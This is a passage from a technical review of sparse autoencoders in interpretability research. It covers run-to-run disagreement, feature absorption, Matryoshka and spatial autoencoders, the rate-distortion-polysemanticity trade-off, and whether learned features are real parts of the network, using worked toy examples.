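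The relaxed archetypal autoencoder thus combines the stability of the older factorisations with the accuracy of TopK. But part of the stability may come from the starting point. The pseudocode in *Archetypal SAE* starts each atom at one of the centres, without any random choice. If every run uses the same centres, every run starts with the same dictionary, whereas ordinary autoencoders start from different random atoms. A fair comparison would start the TopK autoencoders from the same centres too.

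The last column shows that archetypal atoms resemble one another more than TopK atoms do. This is a second complication, because even an imperfect pairing scores well when a dictionary contains many similar atoms.

Stable atoms can still be wrong, so Fel, Lubana and colleagues tested them against known objects. They made twelve sets of collages, each set using 9 to 20 objects and each image combining four of them, and checked whether a single latent could be used to detect a given object. On DINOv2, average accuracy was 0.81 for TopK, 0.77 for k-means and 0.94 for the relaxed archetypal autoencoder. Always answering "absent" would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on the number of objects, so the first two results are weak and the third is a clear improvement. The dictionaries in this test had exactly as many atoms as there were objects, which nobody could arrange for a real network.

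### Why two runs might disagree

Disagreement between runs has at least three possible explanations, and they predict different things:

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Several dictionaries fit the data equally well | Runs reach the same loss, and disagreement persists with longer training; unmatched atoms may span the same subspaces |
| Training fails to reach the best dictionary | Longer training or better codes lower the loss and raise agreement |
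| Each run finds part of a larger set of features | Unmatched atoms turn up again in other runs, and larger dictionaries contain the atoms of smaller ones |

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local optima of a non-convex loss. That explanation fits both top rows, because local optima can be equally good or not.

Some of the disagreement comes from imperfect training. In the experiments on GPT-2, the share of unstable latents fell during training but levelled off near 8% at 10 billion tokens. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) replaced the encoder with sparse coding for each activation. Across four vision and language settings, this raised dictionary agreement by 17.6% and code agreement by 35.9% over the average of six sparse autoencoders. The one-pass encoder's errors therefore seem to add to the disagreement, although the average of the six is easier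 to beat than the best.

The plateau suggests that training is not the whole explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable atoms rarely reappear in other runs, but span nearly the same subspace in each run. They reproduced this with artificial data in 32 dimensions, where 80 true atoms pointed in general directions and another 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly from every seed, but the latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This is the same ambiguity as with the French, legal and numbers atoms. In GPT-2, however, the unstable atoms have an effective dimension of about 450 to 500 out of 768, which is less than the roughly 620 for stable atoms but far more than the two dimensions of a plane. The artificial case therefore shows a possible mechanism, which may not be the one at work in GPT-2.

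*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks that solve physics equations, interprets an average matched similarity of about 0.35 as evidence of different but equally valid decompositions. The number alone can't support that reading, because failed training would also lower the similarity. It should also be compared with the similarity expected by chance, which is high in small layers. For example, the best match among 512 random atoms in 64 dimensions would average roughly 0.37.

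The nine seeds on Pythia provide a test of the idea that runs draw on a larger set of features. If every run picked its latents from one large pool, with an equal chance for each feature, a 42% overlap between two runs would mean that a given latent is missing from any other run with probability 0.58, and from all eight others with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1%. Paulo and Belrose observed 35%. This rules out an equal-chance pool, but a core of common features plus a very long list of rare ones would fit both this result and the finding that frequent latents agree more. Such a list is hard to distinguish from a continuous range of equally valid atoms, because in either case two runs would rarely find the same atom.

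Comparisons between dictionary sizes give this idea some support. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* (2025) reports that in the first layer of a chemistry model, over 80% of a dictionary's atoms had a match with similarity above 0.9 in a dictionary twice as large. The share was 55 to 65% in deeper layers.

Runs can agree less when the dictionary is too small or too large. Song and colleagues trained autoencoders with 80 latents on artificial data with 800 true atoms. The latents had an average similarity of 0.75 to the true atoms and 0.60 to the latents from other runs. With 160 latents for 80 true atoms, the match with the true atoms rose to 0.95, but agreement between runs was still only 0.77. Every true atom had a good counterpart, but the spare latents differed between runs, so agreement can be low even when a dictionary contains nearly all the true atoms.

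In both experiments, agreement between runs was lower than the match with the true dictionary. Song and colleagues treat agreement as a practical lower bound on that match, but this isn't guaranteed in general. PCA returns the same atoms from every seed whenever the variances differ, whether or not those atoms correspond to anything, and two autoencoders that share a bias can make the same mistake.

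Disagreement between runs is a more definite problem for anyone who wants a complete list of a model's features. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that such a list could be used to verify safety properties, such as that the model will never lie. If one run lacks an interpretable latent that another run has, failing to find a concept in a single dictionary is poor evidence that the network doesn't represent it. Pooling runs helps somewhat. Gerasimov and colleagues collected atoms from several seeds, removed near-duplicates and used the atoms that reappeared most often to initialise a new autoencoder of the original size. After brief further training, it explained almost as much variance as a standard one and had far fewer unstable latents. But keeping only the atoms that reappear most often discards the rare ones that a second run would have added to the list.

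## What must concepts be like for the method to find them?

An exact solver, longer training or a second run can bring a dictionary closer to the minimum of its loss. This helps only if the entries of the dictionary at that minimum are the concepts. That was likely in the examples so far, because each concept had a single direction, and French, legal language and numbers could appear with or without one another. In a real network, a concept may occupy several dimensions, imply another concept or persist through a whole paragraph.

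### Where a latent can fire

A ReLU latent fires where w·x + b is positive. This region is a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. JumpReLU moves the boundary but keeps it flat. A single latent of either kind can therefore isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates the activations that contain the concept from all the others.

A TopK latent fires when its value is among the k largest, so the region of inputs where it fires depends on the other latents. Hindupur and colleagues show that, without biases, this region is a union of cones with their tips at the origin. Making an activation ten times longer leaves the same latents active, so TopK can separate concepts by direction but not by strength. In the plane example, with k = 1 and the true atoms as encoder weights, the French latent fires within 60 degrees of d1. A ReLU latent with the same weights and no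 bias fires within 90 degrees, so its region overlaps with those of the other two latents. TopK also activates the same number of latents for every input, although BatchTopK lets this number vary between inputs.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these limits on six round clusters of points in a plane, each standing for one concept. Up to a rotation, the centres are 3·d1, 3·d2 and 3·d3, with −d1, −d2 and −d3 between them. The three inner centres lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane containing an inner centre also contains an outer one. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. A latent scores 0.5 if it fires on every point in the target cluster and in two others of the same size. TopK latents scored about the same on both clusters, and not very well on either.

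The reconstruction error did not reveal the problem. With many active latents, all the designs had similar errors except TopK, whose error was clearly the lowest. TopK had reached a trivial solution that used two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data.

Whether the inner clusters are concepts is a matter of definition. Since −d3 = d1 + d2, a weak mixture of two outer concepts would look the same as an inner cluster. Encoding an inner cluster as a mixture is a mistake here only because Hindupur and colleagues decided that each cluster was a concept. In a real network, we could not tell from the positions of the points whether such a cluster was a concept or a mixture.

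### Distances instead of directions

Their alternative, SpaDE, compares distances. Each latent has a prototype, a point wi in activation space. The encoder computes a score of −λ‖x − wi‖² for every latent, then returns the list of non-negative numbers summing to 1 that is closest to the list of scores. If λ = 1 and the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.2, 0.6 and 3, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). If the second squared distance grows to 1.3, the code becomes (1, 0, 0), because only the nearest latent stays active when every other squared distance is more than 1/λ larger. A latent therefore fires in a region around its prototype, and the number of active latents can vary.

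SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on both the inner and the outer cluster. Round clusters suit a method based on distances, and k-means with six centres would presumably have found them too.

A second test varied the dimension of the concepts. The data were five clusters in 128-dimensional space, each spread equally in all directions of a subspace with 6, 14, 30, 62 or 126 dimensions. Keeping k of p equally important directions loses a share (p − k)/p of the variance, so k = 32 should lose about three quarters of the largest concept's variance. TopK indeed left less than 20% of a concept's variance unexplained only when k exceeded the concept's dimension. The other designs left less than 20% unexplained for nearly all concepts, and with one choice of settings SpaDE's number of active latents almost matched each concept's dimension.

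Hindupur and colleagues found the same ranking on real activations. In a small transformer trained on an artificial grammar, SpaDE had a latent with an F1 of 1 for each part of speech, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. On ten classes of photographs, SpaDE's best latents matched the classes most closely. In all these tests the concepts were mutually exclusive (a noun can't also be a verb, for example). SpaDE's code sums to 1, which is less natural for concepts that can occur together at any combination of strengths, such as "French" and "legal" in a text. SpaDE can also split one concept into several, as it did with one of the six clusters.

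### Days of the week

Hindupur and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models represent the days of the week on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are 51 degrees apart and have an inner product of 0.62. A latent whose weight vector equals Monday's vector and whose bias is −0.7 therefore fires only on Monday. Seven such latents, suitably scaled, can reconstruct every day with one active latent. However, no ReLU latent can fire on all seven days without also firing on texts that mention no day. A ReLU latent fires on a half-plane, and any half-plane that contains all seven days also contains the centre of the circle, where those texts lie.

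The seven atoms describe the activations perfectly, but a list of them leaves out the order of the days. We can recover the order from the inner products between atoms, which are 0.62 for neighbouring days, −0.22 for days two apart and −0.90 for days three apart. Someone who explains each latent separately would miss the order.

A network might represent a continuous quantity, such as the time of day, as a point on a circle. With one active latent and m evenly spaced atoms, the largest squared error is sin²(180°/m), which is 0.19 for 7 atoms, 0.05 for 14 and 0.002 for 70. Adding atoms improves the reconstruction and makes each latent respond to a narrower range of times. The number of atoms on the circle therefore depends on the size of the dictionary, not the number of concepts. If all times are equally common, rotating all the atoms by a few degrees leaves the average error unchanged, so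 there is no reason to expect two runs to find the same ones.

### When one concept always brings another

A text that mentions Monday always mentions a day. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this a hierarchy: a specific concept never occurs without a general one. Let p be the direction of the general concept and c that of the specific one, both of length 1 and at right angles. The data then contain the activations p and p + c, but never c alone. Two dictionaries rebuild them exactly:

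| Atoms | Code of p | Code of p + c | Active latents for p + c | L1 norm for p + c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1 | 1.41 |

The second dictionary is sparser by either measure, so both an L1 penalty and a limit on k favour it. A one-pass encoder can compute its codes. With weights p − c, the general latent is 1 on p and 0 on p + c. With weights √2·c, the specific latent is 0 on p and 1.41 on p + c. The general latent now fires on every instance of its concept except p + c, which is called feature absorption. An exact solver would not prevent this, because the merged dictionary has the lower loss. The uniqueness theorem of Hillar and Sommer doesn't apply, because it requires data that use every set of k atoms, and the pure specific atom never occurs without the general one.

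If the specific concept also occurred alone, the second dictionary would need the code (−1, 1.41) for it, which the non-negativity constraint rules out. But a larger dictionary can include the merged atom alongside the two pure ones, and so use one active latent instead of two whenever the concepts occur together. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) call this feature composition and give the example of a "red triangle" latent, which can form even if colour and shape are completely independent.

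When the concepts vary in strength, the incentive to merge them is weaker but still present. For an activation a·p + b·c with a greater than b, the dictionaries with and without the merged atom both need two active latents, so limiting the number of active latents, k, no longer favours merging. The L1 norm is still lower with the merged atom, at a + 0.41b instead of a + b.

Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four latents on four orthogonal concepts. When the concepts were independent, it recovered all of them. They then made one concept, present in 5% of the activations, occur only with another, present in 25%. The latent for the common concept stopped firing whenever the rare one was present, and the rare concept's atom became the sum of the two directions. The other two latents stayed correct. Merging the directions in this way lowers the average L1 norm for the pair from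 0.30 to 0.27 and the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma-2-2B, using public autoencoders from Google DeepMind. The task was to name a word's first letter. In one autoencoder for layer 3, a latent seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fired instead. Its atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear classifier had learned for "starts with S", about a fifth of the S latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed roughly the same amount of that direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. The effect disappeared when they took the "starts with S" component out of its atom before removing the latent.

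Chanin and colleagues found absorption in all of the several hundred language model autoencoders they tested. Someone who looked only at the words that activate the main latent would see no sign that "short" was missing. They point out that this matters a great deal if the latent is supposed to detect bias or deception.

### A theorem about hierarchies

Tang and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation. In their definition of a hierarchy, a parent concept is present exactly when at least one of its sub-concepts is, as "dog" is present when some breed of dog is. They prove that if some encoder gives each parent one latent that fires for all its sub-concepts, then for any parent there is another encoder in which one sub-concept has its own latent and the old latent fires only for the rest. For example, one latent could fire for border collies and another for every other breed. They combine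 this result with their theorem on spurious minima to argue that training can get stuck in such patterns.

The theorem shows only that suitable encoder weights exist. The step from there to a partial optimum relies on the theorem that failed in the two-concept example with unequal weights. The single-concept approximation of the loss also fits hierarchies poorly, because neither a parent nor a sub-concept ever occurs alone, so both get zero weight. The theory also leaves out the sparsity penalty, which is the reason absorption lowers the loss in the calculation with p and c. That calculation explains absorption better, and it shows that absorption is a property of the best solution, not of solutions where training gets stuck.

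### Nested dictionaries

Since the loss rewards absorption, Bussmann and colleagues change the loss. Their Matryoshka autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls, divides the latents into groups of increasing size, each containing the previous one. Every group has to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it. With group sizes m1 < m2 < … < m, the loss for one activation is

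‖x − (reconstruction from the first m1 latents)‖² + ‖x − (reconstruction from the first m2 latents)‖² + … + ‖x − (reconstruction from all m latents)‖².

(The version that Tang and colleagues used in their benchmark sums over levels of sparsity instead of dictionary sizes.)

For two latents and the activation p + c, the reconstruction loss has two terms, one for the first latent alone and one for both. With pure atoms, the first latent reconstructs p and leaves a squared error of 1. With the absorbed pair, the first latent is inactive and the error is 2. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the reconstruction loss and reduces an L1 penalty by only 0.59λ, so it lowers the total loss only if λ is above 1.7. A λ that large would shrink a coefficient of 1 to 0.15.

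The remedy has a limit, because the merged atom can also come first. It then rebuilds p + c exactly but not p alone. If p + c is more common than p alone, this order gives a lower loss than the pure atoms. In this small case, nesting therefore protects the general concept only if the specific one accompanies it less than half of the time. The small group also pulls the general atom away from p. With the frequencies from the experiment of Chanin and colleagues, the single direction that best rebuilds both activations lies 13 degrees from p, towards c, although the loss term for both latents pulls the atom back towards p.

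Bussmann and colleagues tested the design on artificial data with a tree of concepts, where an ordinary autoencoder absorbed the general concepts and the Matryoshka version recovered them. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary with 300 latents had one for female words. In the dictionary with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on the name "Lily", which had its own latent. On Gemma-2-2B, with 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka autoencoders showed much less absorption than ordinary ones and were better at detecting and erasing chosen concepts. They also left more variance unexplained, which Bussmann and colleagues consider a minor drawback, and took somewhat longer to train.

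Nesting encourages general latents but doesn't determine which ones appear. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will appear in another run or at another level of sparsity.

### Neighbouring tokens and patches

The usual loss adds up a separate penalty for each activation. Under the probabilistic reading that turned the L1 penalty into a Laplace prior, a sum of penalties becomes a product of probabilities:

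p(Z) ∝ exp(−λR(z1)) · exp(−λR(z2)) · … · exp(−λR(zn)),

where zi is now the whole code of activation i. A product of this form means that the codes are independent. Take a concept with coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0) on four successive tokens. The pattern (1, 0, 1, 0) has the same penalty, although a text is much more likely to be in French for two tokens in a row than to switch at every word.

Lubana, Rager and Hindupur (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that language models violate this assumption. They report that activations occupy more dimensions as a text goes on, and that correlations between concepts depend on context. An autoencoder that applies the same prior at every position also assumes that the statistics don't change along the text. A fixed k, for example, gives the first word of a text as many active latents as the thousandth. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each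 activation into a part that the earlier context predicts and a remainder that carries the new information.

A prior that treats tokens as independent still allows their learned codes to be correlated. If an activation has only one good sparse code, the autoencoder can find it for each token separately, and a latent for French will stay active throughout a French paragraph. The prior matters more when several codes fit about equally well, because neighbouring tokens could then help to choose between them.

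Mencattini and colleagues, in their paper on vision models, do use the neighbours. They first show that in DINOv2 the patches around a given patch explain more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image. Their spatial autoencoder then writes the code of each patch as

zi = si + ri,

where si is a smooth part that tends to agree with its neighbours and ri is a local part for edges and small objects. The loss adds a penalty on ‖si − sj‖² for every pair of neighbouring patches. On a row of four patches, the coefficients (1, 1, 0, 0) now incur a penalty of 1 and (1, 0, 1, 0) a penalty of 3. A second term does the reverse for the local part and favours contrast between neighbours. The encoder estimates si from the surrounding patches without looking at patch i, subtracts the resulting reconstruction and encodes the remainder as ri.

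They compared it with ordinary autoencoders on artificial images with known concepts, in 300 pairs of runs for each of four activation functions. The table gives the share of pairs in which the spatial version did better:

| Measure | ReLU | JumpReLU | TopK and BatchTopK (each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with true concepts | 85.7% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Fewer mixed atoms | 87.7% | 96.0% | 100% |
| Correct active latents (F1) | 85.0% | 100% | 100% |
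| Reconstruction | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Mencattini and colleagues report better concept recovery in 288 of 300 settings, or 96%, which matches the average of the first row over the four activation functions. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the improvement. When they removed the neighbour penalties but kept the two-part code, F1 fell by up to 6.9 percentage points. The artificial images also suit the method because they combine smooth regions with small local spots, although the researchers deliberately did not generate them from the autoencoder's own prior.

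On DINOv2's activations for real photographs, they looked for the latent that best detected each labelled object class and compared its F1 score with a linear classifier's. With TopK, the average ratio of the two scores rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. Latents also covered whole regions more consistently, but this is weaker evidence because the loss directly rewards it.

Reconstruction was considerably worse than with the ordinary autoencoder. R², the share of variance explained, was lower by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues regard the loss of fine detail as harmless because concepts cover regions. This is plausible for grass or a ceiling, but less so for an object that fits into a single patch.

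### The price of one concept per latent

Both Matryoshka and most spatial autoencoders lost some accuracy, but their latents matched concepts better. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (May 2026) study when this loss is unavoidable. They borrow two terms from data compression theory, using rate for the average number of active latents and distortion for the average squared error. They also measure a dictionary's polysemanticity, which is 1 minus the squared cosine similarity between each latent's atom and the closest true concept, averaged over all latents. The merged atom (p + c)/√2 contributes 0.5 and a pure atom contributes 0, so the absorbed pair has a polysemanticity of 0.25.

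Their first theorem states that the lowest achievable rate cannot fall when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter and the limit on distortion stays the same. This is true almost by definition, because a stricter limit leaves fewer autoencoders to choose from. It would also hold for any other quantity in place of polysemanticity, and it allows the rate to stay the same when the limit tightens.

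The price becomes specific under stronger assumptions. Suppose that concepts are orthogonal and either present or absent, and that each latent stands for one concept. A concept in the dictionary adds its probability to the rate, and a concept left out adds its probability to the distortion. Therefore

rate + distortion = average number of concepts present.

For the pair with frequencies of 25% and 5%, this sum is 0.30 whichever concepts the dictionary contains. The absorbed dictionary has a rate of 0.25 and no distortion, which no dictionary of pure atoms can match.

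They also work out a case with three concepts and only two latents. Take French, legal language and numbers again, this time in orthogonal directions. One dictionary has pure atoms for legal language and numbers and leaves out French. Another replaces the legal atom by the sum of French and legal language, which fires on every legal text. When both latents may be active at once, the second dictionary has the lower error exactly if

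P(legal and French) > P(legal but not French),

that is, if more than half of the legal texts are French. The autoencoder then does better by treating every legal text as French.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that concepts merge because they occur together, not because they are correlated, and give an example with zero correlation. With zero correlation, though, French texts make up the same share of legal texts as of all texts, so merging requires French to be present in more than half of the data. Rare concepts merge only if one strongly predicts the other. In a language model, this condition fits a hierarchy or a fixed phrase better than two topics that sometimes overlap.

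They conclude that reducing polysemanticity without raising rate or distortion requires changing the training data rather than the architecture. In the toy model, this follows for an autoencoder that already has the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't follow for autoencoders in practice, whose loss may be far above that minimum. The spatial autoencoder with JumpReLU improved both concept recovery and reconstruction on the same data.

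The same paper uses the trade-off to judge nine scores from SAEBench, a public set of tests for sparse autoencoders. Mencattini and colleagues argue that if one of two Gemma autoencoders has both a lower rate and lower distortion, a valid score should rate it as more polysemantic. The score based on automatic explanations gave the opposite order in 89% of the TopK pairs. Probing, the most consistent score, did so in 35%. They infer that none of the scores clearly tracks polysemanticity.

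That inference goes too far, because the theorem compares the least polysemantic autoencoders possible under two sets of limits, while the audit compares particular trained ones. An autoencoder that is worse on both rate and distortion may be a bad one whose atoms are also badly mixed. In that case, its latents really would be harder to explain.

### When a lower loss is a worse guide

If concepts are rare, independent and one-dimensional, a lower loss can be a good sign that the autoencoder has found them. The autoencoder of Chanin and colleagues recovered all four independent concepts by minimising its loss. A lower loss is misleading when the autoencoder can achieve it by merging concepts that usually occur together, by covering a continuous quantity with more and more atoms, or by fitting each patch without regard to its neighbours.

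A larger dictionary makes the first two easier, so comparisons across dictionary sizes need the most caution. Bussmann and colleagues note that larger autoencoders reach lower losses but are often worse at detecting or erasing concepts. They also cite a finding that when a dictionary doubles in size, only about a third of the larger one's latents represent something new. The rest give a sparser version of what the smaller dictionary already contained.

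Making the code sparser at a fixed size can also go too far. In the first-letter task, latents from very sparse autoencoders rarely fired on words with the wrong letter but missed many with the right one. Latents from dense autoencoders had the opposite problem. The best latents came from autoencoders with about 25 to 50 active latents per token in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and colleagues warn against treating these numbers as optimal, because the numbers varied from letter to letter.

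For a concept with labelled examples, a linear classifier trained on the activations is a more direct check than the loss. It shows how well a single direction can detect the concept, and in the first-letter task it did better than any autoencoder latent. The examples that the classifier recognises and the latent misses help to identify why the latent does worse. If they are scattered, the latent's threshold may just be too high. If they are all the same word, as with "short", another latent has probably absorbed the concept for that word.

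## Are the learned features parts of the network?

A latent can match a concept as well as any classifier and still not affect what the network computes. In the plane example, legal language and numbers each had an atom, but a next layer that read only the first neuron could not distinguish them. Calling an atom part of the network is therefore a claim about what the network computes, and a small reconstruction error is not enough to support it.

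### Four tests and their loopholes

If the learned atoms are parts of the network, four things should hold:

- The network's output stays nearly the same when the reconstruction Dz replaces the activation x.
- Changing one coefficient changes the output in the way the feature's label predicts, and leaves other behaviour alone.
- The weights of later layers read the atom's direction.
- The feature does better than simple alternatives, such as a single neuron, a random direction or a linear classifier.

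An atom can pass some of these tests by accident. Suppose the next layer computes w·x with w = (1, 0), so its output depends only on the first neuron. For the text that is French at strength 2 and legal at strength 1, x is (1.5, 0.866) and the output is 1.5. The tied one-pass encoder returned the code (1.5, 0, 0), which misses the legal language. But its reconstruction is (1.5, 0), which also gives an output of 1.5, so the wrong code passes the first test. Using the neurons themselves as atoms passes this test on any network, because the dictionary is then the identity matrix and the reconstruction is exact.

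Interventions have a similar weakness. Adding an amount a of a direction v changes the output by a·(w·v), which is zero only if v is perpendicular to w, so almost every direction steers the network a little, including directions that match no concept. A specific effect predicted from the label is much better evidence than a large effect.

For the third test, the overlap between an atom and the weights that supposedly read it should be well above chance. In 768 dimensions, a random direction and a given weight vector typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.036 in absolute value.

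A feature can also pass one test and fail another. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) finds the same problem with the word "monosemantic", which researchers apply to a unit for at least five reasons: its inputs are coherent, it reliably detects a concept, it has a short description, it plays a single causal role, or it can't be split further.

### One set of activations, two networks

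Suppose two networks are identical up to the activation x. After that, the first network uses only the first neuron, with w = (1, 0), and the second uses only the second neuron, with w = (0, 1). Both produce the same X on the same texts, so a method that uses only X has no basis for giving them different dictionaries. But legal language and numbers have the same effect in the first network and opposite effects in the second, where French has no effect.

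Neither a better solver nor a uniqueness theorem can remove this limit. A uniqueness theorem proves that D is the only dictionary that fits X under the constraints, but X is the same for both networks, so D is too.

The squared error also does not depend on the later weights. An error of 0.5 along the second neuron adds as much to the loss as the same error along the first, although the first network never uses the second neuron's output. A researcher can instead train the dictionary to preserve the network's final output. The loss then depends on the later weights, but only through their effect on the output for the training texts.

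X also depends on which texts the researcher chose. If the researcher leaves out every text with numbers, a dictionary with two atoms is enough, though the network has not changed. The choice matters because one original aim of interpretability was to anticipate behaviour that nobody had yet observed (testingthewaters, 2026, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*). A dictionary trained on ordinary text may have no atom for an unusual situation.

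*the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that treating a dictionary as a list of the network's parts assumes every concept has its own direction and every direction has one meaning. Under that assumption, a large enough dictionary would describe the whole model. Otherwise, it may leave out much of the computation, however large it gets.

### Networks that have learned nothing

A transformer with random weights has learned nothing, so a score meant to detect learned parts should be low on it. Experiments have shown that the usual aggregate scores often fail to distinguish such transformers from trained ones. Some latents from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but an average over all latents can hide the difference.

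A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the input to a layer is already a sparse sum, x = Dz, as when each word contributes its own vector. A random linear layer R turns it into

Rx = (RD)z.

Only the atoms have changed, so if an autoencoder recovers the codes z, its latents fire on exactly the same texts as before, and an automatic explanation based on those texts will score just as well. Real layers are not linear, and random layers may create superposition of their own, but part of what an autoencoder finds was in the text before the network processed it.

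These controls differ from those of Rocchi and colleagues, who kept the trained vision network and randomised the autoencoder. Agreement between training runs was a better measure in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, where most of the stable latents disappeared on a GPT-2 with random weights. Random weights are therefore a useful control for any new score, because if a random network also scores well, the score cannot be evidence of learned structure.

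### When the concept is known in advance

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, trained classifiers for 113 tasks on the codes of sparse autoencoders and compared them with classifiers trained directly on the activations. They also made the tasks harder by giving few examples, making one class rare, corrupting some labels or changing the kind of text between training and testing.

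For each task, the best ordinary classifier on validation data was compared with the best from a larger set that also included classifiers based on latents. Adding the latents did not consistently improve results, though they did win on some tasks.

Latents should have had an advantage here. If a concept had its own latent, a classifier would need only that one number and could learn from a handful of examples, whereas an ordinary classifier has to fit thousands of weights. The result suggests that many concepts have no clean latent of their own, at least in the autoencoders tested, or that ordinary classifiers work well enough without one.

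Probing is weaker evidence on whether the latents are parts of the network. A classifier may outperform a latent by using information that the network never uses, and a latent may score poorly because the people who labelled the data used different categories from the model's. BeFOND's 2026 probing results leave the same question open, since its higher scores also measure what single latents can detect.

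### Atoms made of atoms

If a dictionary listed the network's parts, a larger dictionary should contain the same parts, plus any that were missing. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in two ways in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

To test whether a smaller autoencoder's dictionary was complete, researchers moved latents into it from a larger autoencoder. Some improved the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others overlapped with existing latents and helped only as replacements for them, so the larger dictionary was partly a finer version of the smaller one.

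For the other test, they trained a second sparse autoencoder on the atoms themselves, which in our notation factorises the dictionary as D ≈ D′Z′. On a GPT-2 autoencoder with 49,152 latents, a second dictionary of 2,304 atoms explained about 55% of the variance in D, using roughly four of its atoms to reconstruct each atom of D. The atom for "Einstein" split into directions related to scientists, Germany and famous people.

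This counts against the idea that the original atoms are indivisible, but it doesn't show that the second set of atoms are the real parts. The second factorisation leaves almost half of the variance unexplained and has all the ambiguities of the first. Related concepts may also have overlapping directions because the same later weights need to respond to them. Finding out whether the network assembles "Einstein" from those pieces would require examining the network's weights, which neither dictionary uses.

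### Interventions that work

The best evidence that learned features are parts of the network comes from changing them. Goodfire's *understanding and steering llama 3* describes an autoencoder for Llama 3 8B that the company trained on a large set of chat conversations. Goodfire used gradients to find the features that influence a given answer. In this account of its own product, the company reports that changing those features altered the model's output meaningfully with little loss of performance.

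Chanin and colleagues ran a more precise test on the latent for "short". Removing the latent had no effect once they had taken the "starts with S" component out of its atom, so that component was responsible for the latent's effect. Most steering experiments do not try to identify the responsible component. The result also shows that the latent's obvious label, "short", would have misled readers about its effect in this task.

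Some features pass the second test, but this does not justify the same confidence in the dictionary as a whole. BeFOND's result on RAVEL shows that interventions on latents can sometimes change one attribute and leave others alone. However, Shafran and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders often perform poorly in causal evaluations, and give this as a reason for building features from groups of neurons instead.

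### Fitting what a layer does

A transcoder changes the target of the factorisation. If x is the input of an MLP block and y its output, it minimises

‖y − Dz‖², with z = g(Wᵀx + b),

plus a sparsity term. The atoms now describe what the block writes, the encoder weights describe what it reads, and the fit depends on the block's weights because they turn x into y.

Transcoders make connections between layers easier to follow. An earlier transcoder latent i writes its atom di to the residual stream, and a later latent j reads along wj. The direct influence of i on j is the coefficient of latent i times the inner product wj·di, which is the same for every input. Attention and normalisation between the layers complicate this. With an ordinary autoencoder on each side of an MLP block, the influence passes through the block's nonlinearity, so it varies from one input to the next.

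A transcoder can still get the mechanism wrong while matching every output. Suppose a block adds two digits, and the input has ten entries for the first digit and ten for the second, with a 1 marking each digit. A transcoder can use 100 latents, one for each pair, such as

z(3,4) = ReLU(first digit is 3 + second digit is 4 − 1).

Exactly one latent is active on each input, and its atom is the correct sum, so the transcoder is perfectly accurate and as sparse as possible, whatever method the block uses to add. If the block has a general rule for addition, the transcoder has replaced it with a lookup table. The sparsity penalty also still favours absorption and the merging of concepts that occur together.

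### Factorising the weights

Parameter decomposition applies the same equation to the network's weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, write each weight matrix as a sum of pieces of rank one,

W = u1v1ᵀ + u2v2ᵀ + … ,

where each v is a direction the piece reads and each u a direction it writes. Collecting the u's and v's into two matrices gives W = UVᵀ, an ordinary matrix factorisation. Training looks for pieces such that few matter on any one input. A small auxiliary network predicts how much each piece matters, and the training procedure then scales down the unimportant pieces by random amounts. If the output changes, the prediction was wrong.

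The pieces add up to the network's own weights, so a good decomposition has no reconstruction error. It also does not need to assume that activations are sparse sums of concepts. For example, the layer that reads only the first neuron has the weight matrix w = (1, 0). This matrix has rank one, so a single piece is enough, whereas a dictionary of the same activations had three atoms. The piece treats legal language and numbers alike because the layer does.

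The old ambiguity returns as soon as the layer reads more than one direction. If the next layer copies both neurons, W is the identity matrix. It's the sum of two pieces, one for each neuron, but it is also exactly

⅔·(d1d1ᵀ + d2d2ᵀ + d3d3ᵀ),

with one piece for each concept. The weights allow both, so the choice depends on which set needs fewer pieces on the inputs used, and the data come back in. Here the neurons win. A purely French text needs only the first neuron's piece, whereas all three concept pieces contribute to its output. So the method can prefer pieces that match no concept, even where every concept has a direction.

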